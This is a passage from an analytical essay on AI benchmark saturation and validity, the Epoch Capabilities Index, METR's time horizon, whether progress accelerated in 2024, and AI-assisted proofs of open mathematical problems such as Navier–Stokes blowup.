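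The index also leaves out half of the definition of saturation, because it measures how closely the top models' scores cluster but not how near they are to the ceiling. LiveBench has an index of 0.99, although its leading models score about 79%. On GPQA Diamond, the top five scores ranged from 82.9% to 87.7% when Akhtar and colleagues recorded them, which gives an index of about 0.88 for its 198 questions. The best score has since passed 96%. Scores on some of the 29 benchmarks may likewise have stalled with room left to improve.

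### Six possible causes

Akhtar and colleagues tested six hypotheses about what makes a benchmark saturate. One concerned templated tests, which fill fixed patterns with new content.

| Hypothesis | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests saturate faster than private ones | 56 public, 4 private | No clear difference |
| English-only tests saturate faster than multilingual ones | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | English-only tests were more saturated, but also 16 months older on average |
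| Tests written by people last longer than synthetic or mixed ones | Several groups | Expert-written tests did better than others of similar age; synthetic tests were too new to judge |
| Tests with fixed answer options saturate faster than open-ended ones | 28 fixed, 31 open-ended | No meaningful difference |
| Older and more widely used tests saturate faster | All 60 | Age seemed to matter; popularity didn't once age was taken into account |
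| Templated tests saturate faster | 14 templated, 46 others | No significant difference |

Age and test size were the most consistent predictors when Akhtar and colleagues analysed the properties together. The result for size is partly automatic, because the formula for the saturation index includes the number of items. If models score 95% and 93% on both a 100-item test and a 10,000-item test, the index is 0.97 for the first and 0.70 for the second. Larger tests measure small differences better, but this doesn't mean that models take longer to master them.

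The evidence that age predicts saturation is limited. Of the benchmarks released within the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and chance could explain the difference. The effect of age was more consistent in the joint analysis, which accounted for about 88% of the variation in the index. However, that analysis used at least nine kinds of predictor and only 60 benchmarks, so it could fit those benchmarks closely without predicting new cases well.

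Akhtar and colleagues suggest that older tests saturate because developers have spent longer optimising their models for them, though they say their data can't establish the cause. General improvement in models would have the same effect. Many more generations of models have been released since 2018 than since 2025, so a test from 2018 would be more likely to saturate even if nobody had optimised for it.

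Expert-written tests such as ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, still separated the leading models after years of use. This may be because experts write better questions or just because they write harder ones. The joint analysis didn't include models' scores when each test came out, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Do private tests last longer?

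In slides for the ICML 2026 conference, Akhtar and colleagues list private test sets among the "myths" about preventing saturation and say such sets have no protective effect. This claim is based on only four private benchmarks. In an earlier draft, the team counted eight and reached the same conclusion.

Four private tests are too few to establish whether secrecy delays saturation. If each had the same 48% chance of saturating as the whole sample, all four would avoid saturation by chance about 7% of the time. Even if none of them had saturated, a simple count would therefore have missed the usual 5% threshold for significance. Comparing the index values is more sensitive, but a sample of four could still easily miss a large benefit. The study found no evidence that secrecy delays saturation, but it didn't show that secrecy has no such effect.

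Keeping a test private can also be useful without delaying saturation. Leaked answers raise scores, but the index measures only how far apart the scores are. If the top five models all score about 95% on a public test because they memorised some answers, and about 95% on a private test because they can solve the problems, the index will be about the same for both. If only one developer's model has seen the answers, the leak may widen the gap between scores and make the test look less saturated.

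If a larger study confirmed that private tests saturate as fast as public ones, leakage would be a poor explanation for most saturation, because models can't memorise questions they have never seen. Real progress could still explain it, but so could optimisation for a familiar format. A developer that knows what a private test is like can produce thousands of similar practice questions and keep whichever training methods raise the score. Bean and colleagues warn that a widely used benchmark can effectively become contaminated as researchers gradually select techniques that suit it.

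Testing the same knowledge in a different format would help to separate progress from this kind of optimisation. The experiment that removed GPQA Diamond's answer options did this, and scores fell by more than 20%. New questions in the old format, like those in GSM1k, can detect memorisation but not dependence on the format.

LiveBench and LiveCodeBench do not clearly offer further evidence against leakage. Their makers regularly add new questions and both have high published indices, but neither clearly shows models reaching the ceiling on fresh questions. LiveBench's leading models had stalled well below 100%, and LiveCodeBench still separated its first and fifth models by the usual standard.

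### Are benchmarks saturating faster?

The best-known evidence that benchmarks are saturating faster is a chart Douwe Kiela and colleagues first published in 2021. They updated it in 2023 in Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI*, which says scientists and publications had used the original to demonstrate accelerating progress. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* (2024) includes a version covering twelve benchmarks from 1998 to 2023. Scores rise slowly towards human level on older tests, such as MNIST's handwritten digits, and much faster on newer ones.

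The chart puts all the tests on one scale by setting the best score in each benchmark's original paper to −100 and human performance to 0. For example, MMLU's best original score was 48.9% and its estimated expert score is 89.8%, so GPT-4's 86.4% would appear at about −8. The slope depends heavily on the human baseline. If the chart used the 34.5% that Mechanical Turk workers scored, models would have been above human level from the start. Reaching human level also isn't the same as saturation.

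The benchmarks in the chart also don't saturate steadily faster over time. Contextual AI says that GLUE saturated within a year and SuperGLUE even sooner, but that the curves for the harder tests that followed were slightly less steep. The tests in dispute don't show a steady trend either. MMLU took four years to reach 92%, GPQA Diamond took about two to reach 93%, and SWE-bench Verified took 20 months to reach 94%, but GSM8K, which is older than the last two, reached 91% within about two years.

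A much larger survey has the opposite weakness, with many benchmarks but little detail on each. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision from the website Papers With Code. They sorted 1,079 curves of record scores by shape:

| Shape of the curve | Number | Share |
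|---|---|---|
| Continuous growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early growth, then little change | 378 | 35% |
| Little change, then a sudden jump | 241 | 22% |

Ott and colleagues concluded that many benchmarks quickly approach saturation or stagnation, especially in recent years. However, their second group includes tests that had reached their ceiling, tests on which methods had stopped improving, and tests researchers had lost interest in. They also estimated that the website had only about a third of all record results, so some curves may look flat because later records are missing. Their analysis required at least five record scores over at least a year, which excludes any benchmark that models solved within months. The scores end in mid-2021, before three of the four disputed tests existed.

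Even accurate lifetimes would be hard to interpret, because designers choose how difficult to make a test. They usually aim just beyond the best current models. Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, excluded questions that models could already answer. A test's lifetime is roughly the gap between the models' starting ability and the ability needed to saturate it, divided by the speed of progress. Suppose models gain 10 points a year on some common scale of ability. A test that requires a gain of 40 points will last four years, and one that requires 20 will last two. If designers switch from the first to the second, lifetimes halve even if AI progress doesn't speed up.

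Faster progress can also leave benchmark lifetimes unchanged. This happens if, for example, progress doubles in speed and designers aim twice as far ahead. Separating the speed of progress from the difficulty of new benchmarks requires a scale that covers many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) provides one and found that estimated capability rose linearly over time.

Looking only at tests that have already saturated creates another bias. If half of all benchmarks always lasted two years and half lasted six, every test from 2018 would have saturated by the end of 2026, after an average of four years. Only the short-lived half of the tests from 2023 would have saturated, after two years. A chart of saturated tests would show the average lifetime halving, even though benchmarks were lasting as long as before.

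A fairer comparison would measure what share of all benchmarks released in a given year, including those that never saturated, had saturated two years later. The 42.9% that Akhtar and colleagues report for benchmarks up to two years old is close to this measure, because it also counts unsaturated tests. But it covers only one recent period, so it shows that many tests now saturate quickly, not that earlier tests took longer. Calculating the same share for tests released in 2018 or 2020 would show whether saturation has sped up.

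### How well do benchmarks measure what they claim to?

A short lifetime is a problem mainly if the test didn't measure the intended ability. Bean and colleagues published the largest review of whether benchmarks do this in November 2025. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, mostly from 2020 to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening with GPT-4o mini left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then selected 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark, and they answered 21 questions about each.

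| Finding | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Define the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Give evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compare the results with another benchmark of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compare models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compare the test with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
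| Use complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Even when papers gave a definition, it was contested almost half the time, as with "harmlessness". Many papers also took questions from whatever source was convenient. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam for American school pupils. Pupils take it without a calculator, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model could do well on AIME and still struggle with the same kind of problem when the numbers are larger.

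The low rate of statistical testing matters for saturation because, without an estimate of uncertainty, readers can't tell whether a benchmark can still distinguish between two models.

These figures describe what the papers reported, which isn't quite the same as how good the tests were. A benchmark can measure an ability well even if its makers never explain why. For most papers, only one reviewer answered the questions. When two reviewers assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, such as SWE-bench Verified.

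Bean and colleagues also assessed GSM8K in detail and judged it generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but they objected to treating it as a test of general logical reasoning. They thought contamination had probably contributed to its rising scores, citing some models' lower scores on GSM1k. The best models of 2024 scored almost as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K, however, so for those models, treating GSM8K as a test of general reasoning was a bigger problem than leaked questions.

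Researchers can check such a claim by seeing which other tests a benchmark's scores correlate with. A reasoning test should correlate strongly with other reasoning tests (convergent validity) and less strongly with tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks to 56 AI benchmarks. The second check is probably harder to pass, because more capable models tend to do better at almost everything.

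Akhtar and colleagues found more saturation among the 40 benchmarks with documented problems, such as leaked questions or wrong answers, than among the 20 without. This is the closest evidence that poorly designed tests saturate sooner, since the review by Bean and colleagues didn't measure saturation. Those 40 were also older, at 51.5 months on average compared with 30.9 for the rest. Faults may make a test saturate sooner, but researchers have also had more time to find faults in older tests, and more reason to look for them once scores are high. Auditing every benchmark soon after its release, before anyone knows how quickly it will saturate, would avoid both biases.

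## Long scales: the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon

Measuring how fast AI improves requires a scale that outlasts individual tests. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. How long a test lasts depends partly on how difficult its designers made it. Even before it saturates, it separates only the models that score somewhere in the middle of its range.

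Researchers have built two longer scales. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model. METR's time horizon measures a model's ability by how long people take to do the tasks it can complete.

### How the index joins benchmarks

The index gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* connects these to the model's score with an S-shaped curve:

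score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Suppose two models are tested on a benchmark with a slope of 1. The first scores 88%, which puts it 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, because σ(2) ≈ 0.88. The second scores 27%, which puts it 1 unit below, because σ(−1) ≈ 0.27. The two models are therefore 3 units apart.

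The same arithmetic can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose an old model scores 88% on an easy test and 27% on a hard one, both with a slope of 1. The hard test is then 3 units more difficult. If a new model takes only the hard test and scores 88%, it is 3 units more capable than the old one. Real scores are never this consistent, so a program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once. The scores come from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The program doesn't use release dates or computing power, so any trend over time has to come from the scores.

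Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Both the zero and the size of a point are arbitrary, so a model at 150 isn't 15% more capable than one at 130.

According to Epoch AI's analysis of data from 1 September 2026, the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, and by 6 points a year among non-reasoning models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. The September trend line predicted about 168 for that date, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174. The comparison is approximate because Epoch AI switched the index to a new statistical method on 4 November. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new method gives better-justified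 estimates of uncertainty.

The slopes also help explain why some benchmarks saturate sooner than others. WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning tasks) and the ARC-AGI puzzles have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but very different slopes. The last two rows of the table apply the two rates of progress to these benchmarks.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at 140 on the index | 39% | 25% |
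| Expected score at 150 on the index | 59% | 72% |
| Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |
| Time needed at 14 points a year | 2.5 years | 11 months |
| Time needed at 6 points a year | Almost 6 years | Just over 2 years |

Scores on one benchmark can therefore rise quickly because AI is progressing fast or because the benchmark has a steep slope. For the same models, someone who saw only the ARC-AGI scores would infer much faster progress than someone who saw only the WeirdML scores.

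Combining many tests also limits how much one bad test can distort the result. If only GPQA's answers leaked, a model's GPQA score would be out of line with its other scores and would shift its index value only a little. But a fault that many benchmarks share would raise the index. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can train models for particular benchmarks and that the index may then overestimate those models. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively.

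### One ability or many?

Giving each model a single number makes sense only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. To check this, Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank models, using only benchmarks where every pair had at least five models in common. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same field, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different fields.

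Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. A model from 2019 will rank below one from 2025 on almost any test, so benchmark scores for models released over many years correlate strongly whatever the benchmarks measure. In the same way, shoe size, vocabulary and arithmetic skill correlate among children of different ages because all three increase with age. Comparing the benchmarks on many models released at about the same time would be more informative.

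Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for the common dimension directly. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that explains the most variation between models. The first combination explained about half of the variation, and every benchmark listed for it had a positive weight, as expected of a general capability factor. GPQA Diamond had the largest weight, and SWE-bench Verified was also listed. If leaked questions peculiar to GPQA had caused most of the rise in its scores, they would probably fit the common pattern less well. However, many models had taken only some of the tests, and the analysis filled the gaps with estimates from similar models, which may have made the common dimension look stronger than it is.

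A second, much weaker dimension was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, hence the dimension's name, "Claudiness", and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the common dimension. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves the model's performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs its own training, but scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay to train them all.

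AI progress has been both narrow and general. AlphaGo became better than any human at Go but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

Benchmark scores look much the same under either explanation. If a new model gains 10 points in mathematics, coding and science, its developer may have improved one general ability or run three separate training programmes, and the results would be identical. The difference would show on a task that nobody had trained for, where the model should improve in the deep world but not in the contingent one. Epoch AI suggests looking for an unusual, unleaked benchmark and checking whether it follows the common dimension. But outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model, because they don't know what was in its training data.

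Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, but this focus didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on training material for particular industries also supports this explanation, although that material might improve other abilities too.

Saturation is evidence of progress under both explanations, since a model that has learned mathematics, coding and science separately has still learned them. The explanations differ on how far anyone can generalise from a saturated test. If the deep explanation is right, 95% on GPQA Diamond is a reason to expect improvement at tasks that no benchmark covers, but if the contingent one is right, it is only weak evidence about tasks that nobody has trained models to do.

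### What larger samples of models show

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 open models that had taken the same six benchmarks. They compared several possible structures, including one general ability, six unrelated abilities, and a general ability combined with a separate one for each benchmark. They settled on the last, which predicted held-out answers better than a single general ability did and explained the correlations between questions better than six unrelated abilities did.

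Some questions were more closely related than even this structure could explain, so a benchmark's score may count nearly the same thing several times. About 40% of the variation in scores was linked to model size, with larger models generally doing better. Another 9% or so was linked to who had submitted the model and how they had documented it, which was more than the model's basic design explained. After Hardy and colleagues allowed for these influences, progress on one benchmark sometimes went with worse performance on another.

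Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, raises a more basic doubt about the general factor. In results from the same public leaderboard, the dominant factor appeared to stand in for model size, measured by number of parameters. Size would then play the role that age plays in children's test scores. Kearns instead treats scores as the result of several separate abilities, which size influences, plus measurement error. This approach removed the dominant factor and fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis. It also predicted results on new tasks better than methods that extrapolate from size without allowing for measurement error.

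If Kearns is right, a strong general factor doesn't prove that models have one general ability. But the finding may not apply to the best current models, because both studies used open models, many of them modified copies of a few originals. Leading companies have also improved their models by training them to reason at length, which raises scores even if the models don't get larger.

A single scale also works better for language models than for a mixture of models and people. Most people solve ARC-AGI puzzles almost perfectly and do little better than guessing on GPQA, while many models have shown the opposite pattern, so no single ranking of people and models can be right for both tests.

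### METR's time horizon

METR measures difficulty by how long a task takes a person. It times skilled people on a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, points out that the curve has almost the same form as the index's:

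probability of success = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and h is the model's time horizon, the value of t at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon and a slope of 1 (using natural logarithms) should complete 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The model itself may work much faster than a person.

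METR's time horizon is measured in hours, which have a true zero and a fixed size, unlike points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A summary of AI trends by Globaia puts the horizon at 2 seconds in 2019 and roughly 17 hours in April 2026. That is about 15 doublings in seven years, or one every six months.

The exponential growth of the horizon and the linear growth of the index largely reflect the same thing. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 5 points higher than Claude Opus 4.5, and its horizon was 1.3 doublings longer, at 719 minutes compared with 293. If the relation still holds, index growth of 14 points a year means the horizon doubles about every four months.

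METR's task suite has begun to saturate. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed over 80% of the tasks, and only about a dozen remained that leading models couldn't do reliably. The model's time horizon was about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval reached up to 60 hours because so few tasks were hard enough to show where the model would start to fail. Lewis estimates that every 6 percentage points on the suite correspond to about one doubling of the horizon. At that rate, the remaining fifth of the tasks would leave room for only about three more doublings. According to Globaia, METR now flags measurements above 16 hours as less reliable.

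Near this limit, a model's estimated horizon can also fall when its results improve. Opus 4.6 failed some very short tasks, and changing all those failures to passes lowers its estimated horizon by about 25%. Lewis explains that the failures had made the fitted curve flatter. Without them, the best-fitting curve is steeper and drops to 50% at a shorter task length.

Extending the suite is expensive because people have to do the new tasks too. Having two specialists complete every task in a set of 50 that take 32 hours each would require 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost over $1 million, more than eight times as much as GPQA.

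### Upper limits on dangerous capabilities

AI companies use test failures as safety evidence. If a model can't complete the steps a dangerous project would require, its developer can argue that it is too weak to carry out the project. A nearly perfect score can't support this argument, because it shows that the model is at least as capable as the test requires but not how much more it could do.

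Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude Opus 4.6. It had used tests to rule out that earlier models had reached the next risk level in its safety policy, which includes the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. Opus 4.6 reached the top of those tests. Anthropic then asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model had this ability, and they said no. They may well have been right, but outsiders can't check their judgment as they could a test result, and the researchers were assessing their employer's product.

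Other kinds of evidence also have drawbacks. Trials that measure how much AI helps people with a dangerous task can take months, by which time newer models may be out. Outside auditors can see confidential information, but the public has to trust them. METR took this approach in an assessment of Anthropic published on 5 November 2026. Globaia reports that METR estimated progress at the company had about doubled in speed, and that METR thought the public had to rely too much on its judgment.

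In a safety test, poor set-ups that make a capable model look weak are more dangerous than faults that inflate its score. If a model fails despite having seen leaked answers, the failure is even more reassuring. But Scale AI's early limits on turns and cost, for example, greatly lowered GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Pro. A similar mistake in a safety test could lead a company to release a model because of a failure that the set-up had caused.

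Saturation doesn't show that a model is dangerous, since a test can be too easy to measure the risk. But a developer that relied on the test has to find other evidence, whether the saturation reflects AI progress or a weak test.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI first reported that growth in the index's best score sped up by 90% in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. The earlier rate depended partly on models from before 2023, whose index values are very uncertain. Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up, by 40%, in October 2024.

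Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested the claim more thoroughly, mostly with data from 2023 onwards. It used four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a scale built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML. For each measure, it fitted eight kinds of trend to the early data and checked how well they predicted later results. The trends included a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and curves that steepened over time.

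Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The best fit for these three was a pair of lines, in which reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several steeper curves also fit individual measures well, so the exact rate is uncertain. Companies had also begun to release models more often, which can make progress look faster, but the result held when the analysis allowed for this.

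WeirdML was the exception, best fitted by a single straight line. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training hadn't focused on such conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real change.

The three positive results aren't fully independent. The index and the mathematics scale share several benchmarks, and all three measures lean towards mathematics and programming. Companies have concentrated on these fields, which suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check. The contingent explanation would also predict this pattern of faster progress where companies trained most and no visible change on WeirdML.

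### The missing unit

Lewis objects that none of these measures has a true unit of capability. Nobody has shown that one more index point is the same increase in capability everywhere on the scale, the way one more degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature. Without such a unit, "twice as fast" has no definite meaning.

The index's formula determines what counts as an equal step. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 50% to 73% and going from 88% to 95% are each worth about one unit. A straight-line formula would make the first step more than three times as large as the second. Lewis notes that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that a straight line with flat ends fitted the scores as well as the S-shaped curve did. The data therefore can't show which steps are truly equal.

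Another reasonable curve would leave the overall trend much the same, as Lewis accepts. Comparisons between individual jumps are more doubtful. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 may have been twice as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though many people had been more impressed by the earlier one. Either sparse data on the older models or the scale's arbitrary unit may explain the mismatch.

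Measuring capability in hours doesn't solve the problem, even though hours are a real unit of time. Opus 4.5's horizon was 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6's was 426 minutes longer. If capability rose in proportion to the horizon, one update to Claude would have added more capability than all previous AI progress. Lewis thinks this is implausible and suggests that the exponential growth may reflect people more than AI, because the time people need rises steeply as tasks get harder for them. Taking the logarithm of the horizon avoids this implication, but then the unit of capability is no longer the hour.

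### Could two measures share one fault?

The index and the time horizon both sped up in 2024. Lewis argues that both may reflect a change in the tests, in which case they would not be independent evidence of faster progress. Benchmark makers design tests to separate current and upcoming models, so the tests change as the models do. When reasoning models arrived, so did many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step problems. These tests measure what the new models are best at, and adding them to the index may have skewed its measure of general capability towards those strengths.

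Lewis found some signs of this in the version of the index in use before November 2026. On average, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier benchmarks. The index includes a correction for slope, but the correction relies on every benchmark's curve having the same shape.

METR's suite also joins two kinds of task. The easiest quarter are mostly single software actions, while most of the rest are longer projects. If a project takes ten actions and a model completes each with a probability of 90%, it will finish the project 35% of the time. Raising that probability by 5 points, to 95%, raises the project's success rate by 25 points, to 60%. Scores should therefore rise faster once models reach the longer tasks, and they did start to rise faster at about the 25% mark, where those tasks begin.

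On this account, the index and the time horizon agree because both shifted to harder reasoning tasks when reasoning models arrived. WeirdML, a single test with a low slope, showed no acceleration, which also fits. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. The new tests may simply be better at separating models, and if the index corrects for this as intended, the acceleration is real.

In the comments on the essay, one reader said that nearly everyone who works on these measures already agrees about their limits. Another argued that the index's straight line and the time horizon's exponential curve show the same progress in different units, so they don't conflict. Lewis had said much the same, and this argument doesn't address whether both measures share a fault.

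Epoch AI's explanation of the index, by contrast, treats a rise from 100 to 110 as in theory just as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, and a change in the trend's slope as a real change in the speed of progress. It also says that other things people care about, such as the time horizon, needn't rise linearly with the index. In simulations, Epoch AI could detect a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months. Detecting a change in the trend doesn't show whether the models or the tests caused it.

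GPQA Diamond can help with that second problem because its questions have stayed the same since 2023. The best score rose more than twice as much in the four months from GPT-4o to o1 as in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. New benchmarks can't have caused this jump, so at least part of the 2024 acceleration was probably real. But GPQA tests the kind of reasoning that o1's training strengthened, so the jump doesn't show that progress sped up in general. It also can't show whether the faster pace lasted, because scores soon neared the ceiling.

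The best check would be to run models from 2023 to 2026 under the same conditions on one unchanged set of tasks outside mathematics and programming. The tasks would need a range of difficulty wide enough for all of the models. If scores on tasks that companies hadn't trained for also rose faster after 2024, Lewis's explanation would be much weaker. A steady rise would suggest that the acceleration was limited to the skills that reasoning models and the newer benchmarks have in common.

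## Open problems and forecasting contests: tests with no answer key yet

Every fixed test has an answer key, which can leak into training data or contain mistakes. Unsolved mathematical problems and questions about next month's election have no key yet, so a model can't have memorised the answers and an examiner can't have recorded them incorrectly.

Tests with no answer key yet can still have flaws similar to those of other benchmarks. A model may have already read most of the ideas it needs for a proof, or the people checking the proof may have misstated the theorem. A forecasting question can be so badly worded that people dispute the outcome.

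A sceptic should still learn much more from a solved problem than from a saturated test. The sceptic in the earlier worked example put the probability that general capability had risen at 0.20, and raised it only to 0.24 when a test saturated. Suppose the same person thinks that models would solve a famous open problem with probability 0.10 if capability had risen and 0.005 if it hadn't. A solution then raises the sceptic's belief to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.004) = 0.83. A failure lowers it only to 0.18, which is weak evidence against progress, because even much better models would probably have failed.

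### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made them the subject of one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The question is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit within a finite time. The main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

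where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f an outside force. A mathematician could choose a flow that blows up and use the equation to calculate the force it needs, but that force would usually blow up too. The hard part is to find a flow whose large terms cancel so precisely that f stays smooth.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a fluid that starts at rest and is driven by a smooth force can form a shrinking vortex that spins ever faster, while the fluid's energy stays finite. This resolves the prize problem, because one of the official versions allows such a force.

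OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and checking it. Lean is a programming language for proofs, in which a computer accepts a theorem only if every step of its proof follows from earlier ones. The computer doesn't check that the formal theorem is the one mathematicians had in mind. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor therefore advise mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*. A wrongly stated theorem is an open problem's closest equivalent to an answer-key error, but people can look for it by reading a short statement instead of the whole proof.

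OpenAI's staff made many of the strategic decisions. On 1 September, they heard a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, and they set groups of AI agents to work on all the open ones. For Navier–Stokes, they asked some groups to prove that smooth flows never blow up and others to prove that they can. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents proved blowup in an easier problem, the Euler equations (the case without viscosity) with no outside force. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler proof and passed the most useful ideas between groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI says the shared ideas came from the agents, not from the staff.

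Much of the strategy was already public, however. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI relied heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain. They build a flow from infinitely many layers, none of which blows up alone. In a post on 8 September, the mathematician Terence Tao explains that the larger-scale parts of the flow amplify small, rapid ripples until the ripples take over, and the next layer repeats the process. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the combined force wasn't smooth enough for the prize problem, and making it smooth enough was the missing step.

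OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they had access to published work on the problem. RTVE's *El "juego de ecuaciones" que acercó a matemáticos españoles* (2026) reports that OpenAI corrected its announcement to recognise the Spanish researchers' contribution.

A dispute over credit raises the possibility that the model had also learned from unpublished work. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had used several companies' models, including OpenAI's, to prove blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw this work before it was released, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. If it did, less of the idea would be the model's own. But the model couldn't have learned a complete answer from the pair, who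 had only an unverified proof for an easier version of the Navier–Stokes problem, and it would still have had to deal with full viscosity.

### Blowup without an outside force

In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without any outside force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, says that they used AI heavily and that the proof has a Lean version. The proof follows one of the routes experts had expected to work. A computer builds an approximate solution in which the same pattern repeats at smaller and smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution exists close to it. The written version still needs work to present the proof properly.

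The contributions of people and models are harder to separate here than in OpenAI's project. Buckmaster and Alpöge had begun working with language models about a year earlier, and Scientific American reports that their progress was slow until their first Euler result in August. Buckmaster described the first machine-written proof Alpöge sent as "the most horrendous I have ever read", and the two spent weeks rewriting their arguments.

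With Matei Coiculescu, they also proved in November that the Euler equations can blow up without an outside force. That proof is weaker evidence against memorisation, because OpenAI had announced a solution to the same problem two months earlier. An open problem can serve only once as a test with no available answer, since a published solution may end up in the next model's training data.

Alpöge also used an internal AI model to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a central conjecture in number theory. The proof exists only as an enormous Lean file. Tao reports that, on a very early reading, it seems to use the full power of modern number theory. Mathematicians can be sure that a result like this is correct long before they know which of its ideas are new.

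### The invariant subspace problem

In a finite-dimensional complex space, every linear transformation maps some line into itself. Such a line is called an invariant subspace. For decades, mathematicians didn't know whether something similar holds in infinite-dimensional Hilbert spaces, which have lengths and angles like ordinary space. One example is ℓ², the space of infinite sequences whose squared sizes have a finite sum. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator (one that can't stretch vectors by more than a fixed factor) on such a space has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space.

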